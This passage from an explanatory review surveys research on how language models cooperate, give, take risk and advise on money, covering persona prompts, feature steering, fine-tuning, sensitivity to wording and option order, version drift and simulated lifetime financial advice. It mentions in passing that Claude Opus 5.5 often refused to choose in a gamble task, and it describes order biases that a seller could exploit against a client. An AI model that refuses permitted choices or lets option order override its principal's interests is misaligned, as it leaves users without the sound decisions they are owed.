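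Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *The Memory Curse*, a 2026 paper on the effect of long histories on play, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. It cooperated 99 per cent of the time with a history length of 1 and 25 per cent with a length of 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time at both lengths.

In October, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which reason before answering, cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time. This was no less than the older models, which ranged from about 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5. The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of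 the time with generous partners but only 18 per cent with exploitative ones.

The same models played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. In one reply, GPT-4o defected because both players had defected in the round before, although cooperating would have earned more. The newer models cooperated in every round.

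Reasoning may therefore make a model follow the payoffs more closely, which reduces cooperation in a one-shot public goods game and increases it in a harmony game. But the generations also differ in size and training, and the newer models had to explain every move while the older ones mostly didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game when the researchers reduced their reasoning, so some of the improvement probably comes from training.

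Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 all reason before answering, but they played the last round very differently, so the reasoning stage alone can't explain the difference. Against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated in round 20 and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if it had a bad one.

### Giving the model a character

Prompts are the easiest source to test because anyone can change them. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 one of five kinds of role, each in three wordings. The competitive roles included a "ruthless equities trader", and the altruistic roles included a "selfless philanthropist". The control prompts described a helpful assistant or a participant in an experiment, or gave no role. The model then played a six-round prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game.

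| Role | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles ranked as expected in both games, but they affected behavior much more in the dictator game. The competitive characters gave away almost nothing there, yet cooperated in a third of their prisoner's dilemma rounds.

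In the November release, the competitive characters cooperated about as often with a partner that always defected as with one that copied their moves. They therefore don't seem to have cooperated to keep their partner cooperating, as a selfish player might. The model was apparently better at predicting what a ruthless trader would do with a pot of money than what one would do in a repeated dilemma.

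The table shows why a role that works in one task needs testing in the next, but its models are old, so it doesn't show how a current model would play the trader. The effects of other instructions have varied just as much. One sentence about maximising points ended cooperation in three of the models that Pal and colleagues tested. In the experiment by Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues, assigning personalities to models hardly changed how often they accepted low offers.

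### Finding the features behind giving

A single adjective can change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (latest version October 2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct divided $100 in a dictator game. It gave 46.4 per cent with a neutral prompt, 49.1 per cent when prompted as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1 per cent when prompted as "a selfish decision maker". The researchers used the generous and selfish prompts to find out what changes inside the model.

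As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites that list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something recognisable. In this study, one feature made the model more likely to write "zero", and another made it more likely to write "split" or "50".

The researchers subtracted the numbers for the selfish prompt from those for the generous one. They then scored each feature by how closely it lined up with the difference:

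score = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d

Here h is the list of numbers in a layer, d is the feature's direction, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They repeated this with eight variations, such as a different amount or "egoistic" in place of "selfish", and kept only the features that scored strongly and with the same sign every time. This left 2,048 features, 0.024 per cent of the total, with the most around layer 20 of 32.

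To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that are relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing 327 features associated with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.6.

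They then combined the useful features into one "steering vector" and added it to the model's internal numbers while the model read a neutral prompt. This moved the model towards an even split, and subtracting the vector moved it towards giving nothing.

This is much stronger evidence than a model's own explanation of its choice, because changing the features changed the result. It does not show where the features came from, but running the same procedure on the base version of Llama would help determine whether they existed before post-training.

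### Training a model to a chosen attitude to risk

Steering requires intervening every time the model runs, while fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, changes the model itself. Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning to give Llama 3.1 8B Instruct two chosen levels of risk aversion in their portfolio task. They measured risk aversion as β, which was 0.009 for the untuned model, and their targets were 0.0045 and 0.0001, the second of which is almost risk-neutral.

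For each pair of portfolios, they used the formula from the previous section to calculate the value V of each option at the target β. They then turned the difference into the odds with which the model should choose A over B:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = κ × (V_A − V_B)

The number κ sets how decisive the model is. Training adjusted the model to bring its log-odds closer to these target values. Extra penalties discouraged shortcuts, such as always favouring the first option.

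Portfolios A (8 per cent, standard deviation 15) and B (12 per cent, standard deviation 30) from the previous section show what this does. Using the fitted values of κ, the formula gives:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned (β = 0.009, κ = 0.04) | 5.4 | 2.5 | 47% |
| Tuned towards β = 0.0001 (κ = 1.00) | 8.0 | 11.9 | 98% |
| Tuned towards β = 0.0045 (κ = 0.72) | 6.7 | 7.3 | 61% |

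The untuned model has a high β but chooses almost at random. Much of the training's effect was to make the model act on its preference. Both targets were also below the original β, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning can make this model more cautious.

On portfolio pairs that the model had not seen in training, the fitted values of β were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but using the standard errors they publish, both targets lie just outside. The misses hardly matter in practice, since an error of 0.000013 in β changes the value of portfolio B by about 0.01 percentage points.

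A more serious problem is that the untuned model's β depends heavily on the wording. In a compact format, the same choices gave a β of 0.00015, already very close to the risk-neutral target. A match to four decimal places is therefore useful only to the extent that it holds when the question is worded differently.

### Whether a tendency carries over

The altruism study has the best evidence that a tendency set in one task affects others. The researchers applied the steering vector from the dictator game, unchanged, to several other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4 per cent of its money to the other player, but it sent 43.2 per cent when the researchers added the vector and 2.8 per cent when they subtracted it. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way.

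But adding the vector also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game. A more generous responder would presumably accept lower offers. The vector may represent a preference for equal shares, which would explain both results.

The feature may also partly represent larger numbers, because a higher answer meant giving more in every prompt the researchers used to find the features. They checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, and the model's answers barely changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so the model may keep giving it even under an intervention that would easily change a free choice. A dictator game that asks how much to keep would be a better check, because a generous model should then answer with a smaller number.

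Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the risk attitude they installed extends beyond portfolios. It can't extend unchanged to every task, because their formula values a return of x at x − βx², which peaks at x = 1/(2β). With β at 0.0045, the peak is about 111. This causes no problem for annual returns in per cent, but a model that applied the same formula to dollars would rank $111 above $200.

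A fairer test would use amounts well below the peak, such as an even chance of 60 tokens or nothing. If the attitudes carried over, the nearly neutral model would value that gamble at about 29.9 tokens and the more cautious one at about 24.6. The 20-token gamble from the previous section would not distinguish the two tuned models, because both should choose it over a certain 9 tokens.

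## Do the same choices come back? Changes of wording, order, language and model version

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B looked strongly risk-averse in one wording of the portfolio question and almost risk-neutral in another. How much a single measurement says about a model's next decision therefore depends on what changes in between. There are four possibilities:

- The identical prompt runs again. A model that gives the same answer has sampling stability.
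- Irrelevant details change, such as the wording or the order of the options. A model that still gives the same answer has perturbation stability.
- The task, the stakes or the beneficiary changes. A model that shows the same tendency anyway has consistency across contexts.
- The developer releases a new version. A change in the tendency from one release to the next is called version drift.

In an invented example, a firm asks a model to choose between a bond fund and a share fund, and it picks the bond fund 100 times out of 100. When the firm swaps the order of the funds, the model picks the share fund 100 times out of 100, because it was picking whichever came first. When the sum rises from $1,000 to $1 million, it picks the bond fund in either order. The next version of the model picks the share fund in either order. The model has perfect sampling stability, but its choice changes with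 the order of the funds, the sum and the model version.

Some of these inconsistencies are worse than others. If a model changes its answer when only the order of the options changes, at least one of the answers is a mistake, unless the options are equally good. But a model that becomes more cautious with larger sums, as several did in the gambles described earlier, may have a good reason.

### One gamble in many wordings

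Mikaelson and colleagues measured the first two kinds of stability with their gamble for 20 tokens, in which the sure alternative ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. They tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6. They swapped the order of the options, changed the reply format, and showed the eleven sure amounts all together or one at a time.

They also wrote 37 "structural" versions of the prompt, which give the same information in a different form. Some replace "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times" or put the options in a table. Others rewrite the instructions in the style of a legal contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. Another set of 31 "semantic" versions consists of the original prompt and versions that add something to it, such as "It is a Tuesday", "My poker group will see your answer" or a paragraph about igneous rocks.

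These are the results in tokens, on a gamble worth 10. The first column is the standard deviation over repeats of the same prompt, and the others give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalent:

| | Same prompt | Structural versions | Semantic versions | Option order | Amounts together or apart | Reply format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
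| GPT-5.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choices of three models hardly changed. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Claude Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models", but their table shows the reverse. Every figure measures variation, and Opus 5 has the highest in every column. Its largest shift, 1.46 tokens, is enough to reverse its choice at one or two of the eleven sure amounts.

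The zeros are slightly weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. For the structural and semantic versions, the researchers left out the fifth of the results that varied most, so a zero means that at least four fifths of the versions agreed. The sure amounts also rise in whole tokens. If a rewording moved a model's true switching point from 9.1 to 9.9, the model would still gamble at 9 and take the sure amount at 10, and its score would stay at 9.5.

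Some of the added sentences aren't really irrelevant. A person might reasonably play more safely after reading "These Tokens matter a great deal; this is the round that counts", so part of Opus 5's response to the semantic versions may be sensible. The same reasoning doesn't justify its shift of 0.95 tokens when the two options swapped places.

The researchers ran a shorter version of the test on OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, each in up to three sizes. The variation mostly shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models varied less than smaller ones. The small versions of GPT-5.4 were an exception to the trend, and the researchers don't know why.

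The choices of small open models can change much more with wording. Buchanan and Foster put their portfolio question to seven open models in three wordings, and Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each ranked as the most cautious in one of them. Llama 3.1 8B came second in the original wording, last in the compact one and first in the third. Anyone using one of these rankings to pick a cautious model would have been choosing partly by the wording of the question. Gemma 4 31B was much steadier, and its estimated risk aversion (β) stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings.

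### A calculation gives the same answer every time

OpenAI's models became more consistent over the same generations in which they became closer to risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes happened because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the option where it is higher. An even chance of 20 tokens has an expected value of 10 tokens whether the prompt reads like a contract or a detective novel, while a judgement about whether the gamble feels worthwhile has no fixed answer.

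The first piece of evidence is that the older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they could explain their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare.

However, poor arithmetic can't be the main reason older models were less steady. Their written explanations, discussed in the section on risk, showed that they could usually work out the expected value but let the story outweigh it more often than newer models do.

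If a model's choices were stable only because it calculates expected values, its cautious choices should be unstable. A test using scenarios in which models had departed from expected value did not simply confirm or refute this.

In three scenarios, the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Rewording these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by 15 to 24 per cent of the range between the gamble's worst and best outcomes, or about 3 to 5 tokens for a gamble between 0 and 20 tokens. In three matched scenarios, the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording these moved the certainty equivalent by only 1 to 6 per cent of the range, although the choices were just as far from expected value.

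Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively explain this by the number of rules that seem to fit. When a low outcome closes a bridge, "never risk the closure" is an obvious rule, and it gives the same answer at every sure amount and in every wording. When a low outcome only means less revenue, the prompt doesn't make clear whether to maximise expected value or be cautious, and a small change in wording can change the choice. On this view, a model's choices are stable when it has one clear rule to apply, and expected value is just the most common such rule.

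The evidence is thin, with three scenarios of each kind. In some of the unstable scenarios, most of the change in choices came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity in question. That instruction settles what the scenario left open, so a model that changes its choice is doing what it was asked.

The pattern is still useful in practice. In the drought scenario from the earlier section, most models chose the crop by its average yield. If a harvest of 1 tonne would mean hunger, the user can state that threshold in the prompt. On this evidence, the model's caution should then be more likely to persist when the prompt is reworded than if the user had left the threshold out.

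The researchers note a limit to this explanation. GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly stable with 20 tokens, but it gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value when the gamble was worth $10 million. A model's choices can stay very stable when details of one small task change, even if the model doesn't follow the same rule in every task.

### Six tests of coherent choice

Economists have older and stricter standards for whether a set of choices is consistent. Buchanan and Foster turned six of these standards into tests, using the same portfolio question and the same one-letter answers. On each test, a score of 1 means the model always met the standard.

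| Test | What it requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | Passing through a point of indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1 |
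| Reflexivity | Giving both letters the same probability when they label identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse option C joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk. This is reassuring, but it is the easiest test, because the right choice doesn't depend on how much risk is worth taking.

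Transitivity matters because a chooser without it can lose money to anyone who notices, through what economists call a money pump. Someone who holds portfolio B and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They then hold B again and have paid three fees.

Buchanan and Foster write that transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 upwards, but their table lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.857, which means about one in seven of the chains that counted for this model ended in a circle. Some of those circles may be noise, because they estimated the model's preferences from 25 sampled answers per pair, and chance can easily reverse a near-tie. Rewording also produced more circles in some models. For example, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.986 to 0.890 in one of the other wordings.

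The models did worst on the last two tests. When A and B were the same portfolio, most models gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both changed the odds between A and B, although it gave no new information about either.

The scores for independence make this look worse than it is, because a model with strong preferences can score badly without changing its choice. The score is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. If the model favoured A by 1,000 to 1, a change of that size would reduce the odds to about 65 to 1, and it would still choose A.

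The fine-tuning experiment confirms this. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same nearly risk-neutral attitude, but with increasing decisiveness. The independence scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, from the least decisive copy to the most. Because the attitude to risk was meant to be identical in all three, the falling score mostly reflects how decisively each copy chose.

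The independence and reflexivity scores are only weakly correlated, at about 0.24 across the twelve published pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 0 for reflexivity and 0.802 for independence. Buchanan and Foster describe the correlation as strong and suggest that sensitivity to position causes both failures, but the two failures may well have different causes.

### When the order of the options costs money

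Results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradict their claim that a preference for position has no economic consequence because it appears only when two portfolios are identical. They showed seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which meant that the order had decided the choice.

This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the two portfolios were equally good by the model's own formula. For Llama 3.1 70B, that last figure was 59 per cent.

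The researchers' estimates make it possible to put a price on a position. Their formula treats a model's leaning towards the first option as the sum of two parts:

log-odds of choosing the first option = κ × (V_first − V_second) + α

V is the value of a portfolio to the model, in percentage points of return after a deduction for risk. The number κ is the model's decisiveness, as before, and α is a bonus for coming first. Order decides the choice whenever the two portfolios differ in value by less than α/κ. For Qwen3-14B, α is 1.38 and κ is 0.63, so coming first was worth about as much as 2.2 extra percentage points of annual return. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was worth 3.6 points. Gemma 4 31B favoured the second position by 0.4 points.

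These are averages, and the bonus varies from pair to pair. For Qwen3-8B even its direction depended on which pairs the researchers had sampled.

The order of the options matters most when the model rates them almost equally. If the model weighs risk exactly as its principal would, the options are also almost equally good for the principal, so the loss is small. But the two often weigh risk differently. Portfolio A from the earlier example returns 8 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 15, and B returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. A model with a β of 0.0053 rates them equally, so their order determines its choice. A client who cares only about the average return would prefer B, and loses an expected $4,000 a year on $100,000 whenever A is in the position that the model favours.

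Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be close to this case. Its β rounds to 0.005, and when given two identical portfolios, it chose the same letter almost every time.

The harm is also likely to be greater when someone else controls the list. If the order is random, the errors at least favour different options. A seller who knows that a model favours the first position can always put the more profitable product there, and can add a useless third option if that helps. The seller then wins most of the close decisions, and the principal's losses add up even if each one is small.

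Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it chooses didn't solve the problem when Buchanan and Foster tried it with four small models. By the calculation above, the value of coming first rose from 4.5 to 14.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma 2 9B. It also rose for Ministral, while Qwen3-8B switched to favouring the second position, and more strongly than it had favoured the first.

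Training can fix position bias, at least in this task. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly risk-neutral without penalising position bias, its reflexivity score was 0.61. When they penalised position bias and used more training examples, the score was 0.99. A user who can't retrain a model can ask each question with the options in both orders and treat a disagreement as a sign that the model has no firm preference.

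### Order in choices about time and morals

Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, behaves fairly similarly to the invented model at the start of this section. It is the main subject of *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 960 investment prompts and gave them to Qwen3-4B and 29 other models. Each prompt offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years.

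Qwen3-4B chose between an option that pays out in six months and one that pays out in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, the model kept its preference after the two options swapped places. Other prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which made the six-month option the right answer because only it could pay out in time. On those prompts, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time.

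A closer analysis showed that the model was choosing by position, although its rate near 50 per cent looked like guessing. If the researchers had used only one order, they would have seen a strong and apparently confident preference. The size of the reward and the style of the labels made almost no difference.

A model that passed an order test without a deadline could therefore still fail it with one. How stable a model's choices are under changes such as reordering the options depends on the task, so a developer's general statement that a model is robust to option order may not apply to every task.

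Of the 30 models, only some of the leading commercial ones made the coherent choice 95 to 100 per cent of the time: the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models used a crude two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines, so a near-perfect score applied only to the range of deadlines tested.

The order of information can affect leading models' judgments when there is no calculation to check. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) cites a finding by Tennant and colleagues from the same year that four frontier models changed their moral judgment in 0 to 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. This fits the idea that stability comes from having one clear rule, since moral questions often involve several conflicting rules.

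### Another language, another scale

Translating a game changes the wording of the prompt but not the payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in five languages with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They also multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the ranking of the outcomes unchanged. Native speakers translated the prompts and checked them by translating them back. The models played 1,800 games in total.

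The researchers wanted to know which strategy a model was following, so they trained a small neural network on artificial games to recognise four of them. Three are always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. The fourth, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats the last move if it turned out well and changes it if not. These are the shares of players that the network assigned to each strategy:

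| | Arabic | Chinese | Vietnamese | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 32% | 32% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Always defect | 30% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 24% |
| Tit-for-tat | 20% | 18% | 23% | 23% | 19% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18% | 22% | 24% | 27% | 29% |

In Arabic and Chinese, about 60 per cent of players followed a fixed plan whatever the other player did, compared with about half in the other three languages. A model would therefore respond to a user's behaviour somewhat less often in Arabic than in French.

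Language affects the players' strategies slightly less than the choice of model does, although Huynh and colleagues conclude that the two matter about equally. The share of players that always defect varies by 8 percentage points between languages and by 12 between models. The shares that always cooperate or play tit-for-tat also vary more between models. Only the share that plays win-stay, lose-shift varies more between languages.

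The size of the payoffs had a larger effect on some models. The share of GPT-4o players that always defected fell from about 49 per cent with the smallest payoffs to 21 per cent with the largest. Claude 3.5 Haiku also became more cooperative, while Mistral Large barely changed. Three small open models showed the same general pattern.

The effect was statistically clear but small. In one test, the size of the payoffs explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in strategy. For GPT-4o and Claude, much of the fall in defection came between the smallest payoffs and the normal ones. The smallest condition uses unusual numbers, such as a penalty of 0.2 for mutual cooperation, so the models may have been responding partly to the decimals rather than the stakes.

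Huynh and colleagues compare the result with an evolutionary calculation in which larger payoffs lead to more defection. The models instead defect less as payoffs grow, which the researchers see as a sign of training towards cooperative behaviour and of human-like reasoning learned from text. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the calculation describes a population whose members copy whoever is doing best, and larger payoffs make them copy success more strictly. It doesn't predict how one player should respond to a bigger number in a prompt.

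Two features of the design also make the results harder to interpret. Every player was assigned a cooperative or selfish personality, so the shares are averages across those personalities and don't show how the models play by default. And about a quarter of the classified players fitted more than one strategy, because tit-for-tat looks the same as always cooperating when the partner always cooperates.

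### From one release to the next

Replacing a model with a newer version can change its choices far more than any rewording does. In Affonso's data, cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive releases, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

| OpenAI | Cooperation rate | Google | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
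| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | | |

Part of the drop in the OpenAI column comes from switching to a smaller model. The column starts with a Mini and ends with a Nano, which is smaller, and the Nano cooperates less in both generations that have the two sizes. But cooperation also fell across versions within each size, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent for the Minis and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the Nanos.

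The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, but size alone may not explain how it differs from the small models. It played only against fixed programs, while the small models also played each other, and the choice of opponents affects the rates. The comparison among Google's models is cleaner, because all three belong to the Flash line and played the same set of opponents.

When an organisation upgrades from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation falls by a factor of eight and defection rises from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is not quite double. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would defect "33 times more frequently". Thirty-three is the factor by which cooperation fell between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The upgrade to GPT-5 Mini would still be a drastic change for anyone who had chosen the old model because it cooperated.

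Attitudes to risk have also changed between model versions. On the gamble for 20 tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues measured a certainty equivalent of 7.23 for the Mini model of the GPT-4 generation and 10.02 for GPT-4.1 Mini. That shift of 2.8 tokens in a single release is nearly twice the largest shift in Claude Opus 5's stability tests, which was 1.46 tokens and came from showing the sure amounts separately instead of together. The Nano models' certainty equivalent fell over a longer period, from 8.97 to 7.06, before GPT-5.6 brought them close to risk-neutral. The main change from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was that the newer model often refused to choose.

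The direction of these changes would have been hard to predict. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative while Google's became more cooperative, although both companies kept releasing more capable models. Anthropic's four most advanced models in Affonso's data stayed within 2.5 percentage points of each other, so drift isn't inevitable, but those models span only two closely spaced generations.

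A model's choices can also drift without anyone deciding to upgrade. Software reaches a model through an identifier, and some identifiers name a dated release while others point to whichever release is current. Buchanan and Foster list GPT-4o as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as "gemini-flash-lite-latest". A company that uses the second kind may end up running a different model from the one it tested.

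## Advising people about money and risk

A firm that relies on a model can use the same model version, question wording and order of options each time. Someone who asks a chatbot about their savings doesn't do this, and often leaves out facts the answer depends on. How much they should put into shares depends on when they will need the money, what else they earn and how large a loss they could stand. If they don't mention these, the model has to make assumptions about them.

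In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected requests for advice from 952 American adults. People described their finances in 43 words on average, and only about a third gave a dollar amount. Their requests for investment advice were even shorter, and 40 per cent of these mentioned attitudes to risk.

For everyone else, the model uses its default attitude to risk, which differs between models, as it did in the portfolio test. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found GPT moderately aggressive, Gemini moderate and Llama more conservative in questionnaires about their own investing styles.

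### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues tested where the advice would lead by simulating 1,000 people who follow it every year from age 22. Each year, a program picked a real request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, share funds and riskier assets such as crypto. The program then drew that year's pay, job losses and market returns.

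The benchmark was a life-cycle model, which calculates the best plan for someone who wants a steady standard of living despite a varying income. The plan is to build up a reserve, hold a broad share fund, move out of shares later in life, and spend the savings in retirement or after losing a job.

The advice does well on the basics of saving and owning shares. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings. Among the simulated people who followed the advice, nearly all came to own shares, and virtually all had more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30. These gains depend on following the advice for decades, though. A single round of advice would raise the average proportion of wealth that respondents hold in shares by only about 5 percentage points, from about 30 per cent.

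The researchers estimated that the savings advice would be optimal for someone with a discount factor of 1.034, who values next year's comfort 3.4 per cent more than this year's, and comfort at 65 nearly four times as much as comfort at 25. Economists normally assume a factor slightly below one. The advice may set high savings targets because people tend to fall short of them, but anyone who followed it exactly would live too frugally.

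The advice also keeps people's spending low when they most need their savings. Over 98 per cent of the withdrawals recommended in retirement were at or below 4 per cent of assets, a common rule of thumb. After a job loss, income fell by about half and recommended spending fell about as much, even though the simulated people had savings to draw on. The advice also rarely included rebalancing a portfolio. If a rising market took shares from 60 to 70 per cent of someone's wealth, the recommended share mostly stayed at 70.

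Some of this comes from what people leave out of their requests. When the researchers supplied every relevant figure and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the discount factor fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss, but rebalancing did not improve. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra answered the ordinary requests with advice similar to GPT-5.2's.

### One answer about risk

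When clients state their tolerance for risk, models rely heavily on it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied independently, and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each. They tested which details best predicted the recommendations. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon mattered far less, and income hardly at all. For GPT-5.4, the weight was spread more evenly across the details.

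Clients can say how much risk they are willing to take, but willingness differs from the capacity to bear a loss. A bold client who needs the money for a house deposit next year still shouldn't have it all in shares. This is why Ross and Lo stress that legal standards require advisers to consider the client's full circumstances.

People's stated tolerance for risk is also unsteady. A US survey asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 which of four levels of financial risk they would accept, and 41 per cent chose a different level the second time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models current in October 2026 the profiles of 800 of these households and changed only that answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt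 moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A model can therefore give similar advice each time it receives the same prompt, yet recommend very different portfolios to one person when that person's answer about risk changes.

Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula to work out how far advice ought to move:

estimated attitude = m + λ × (answer − m)

Here m is the answer that the client's age, wealth and other facts would predict, and λ is the weight that the actual answer deserves. It depends on ρ, the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R², the share of the variation in answers that the facts explain:

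λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the facts predict level 2 and the client chooses level 3, the best estimate is about 2.3. By this reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol should have moved its advice by about 9 points per level, but it moved it by about 27.

That figure assumes that every change of answer is noise, but some people had probably changed their minds, because the 2008 crash fell between the two surveys. Even at a ρ of 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six of the seven models moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as the formula allows. The excess, unlike the swings of 24 to 35 points, also depends on an assumption about how each model turns an attitude into a portfolio.

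Age matters more here than in Ross and Lo's results, but mainly for clients who accept risk. At 10 on a risk-tolerance scale from 0 to 10, the models recommended an average of 85 per cent stocks to clients under 40 and 55 per cent to those aged 60 and over. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to clients of any age, so a 30-year-old who chose 0 and followed this advice would hold no stocks until changing that answer.

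A warning in the prompt that clients' answers about risk are unreliable reduced the swings in the recommendations. But it also raised the average recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 per cent for clients who had refused all financial risk. For clients who really were that cautious, the recommendation went against a clear instruction.

Having the adviser ask the client about an answer that differed from the previous one worked much better. In a scripted test, the unwanted swing in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client said the answer was a mistake. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice still changed by the full amount. Real clients won't always know whether they made a mistake or changed their minds. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a model would ask it unprompted.

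### Sex, race and neighbourhood

Clients' sex also affects the advice, partly through what they write. Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a given year. Prompts written by women lowered it by 0.96 points, whichever label they carried. The label's effect is clearly a fault in the model. The effect of women's prompts may not be, because women wrote more about debt and safe deposits, and advice should respond to that. Labels for race made no detectable difference.

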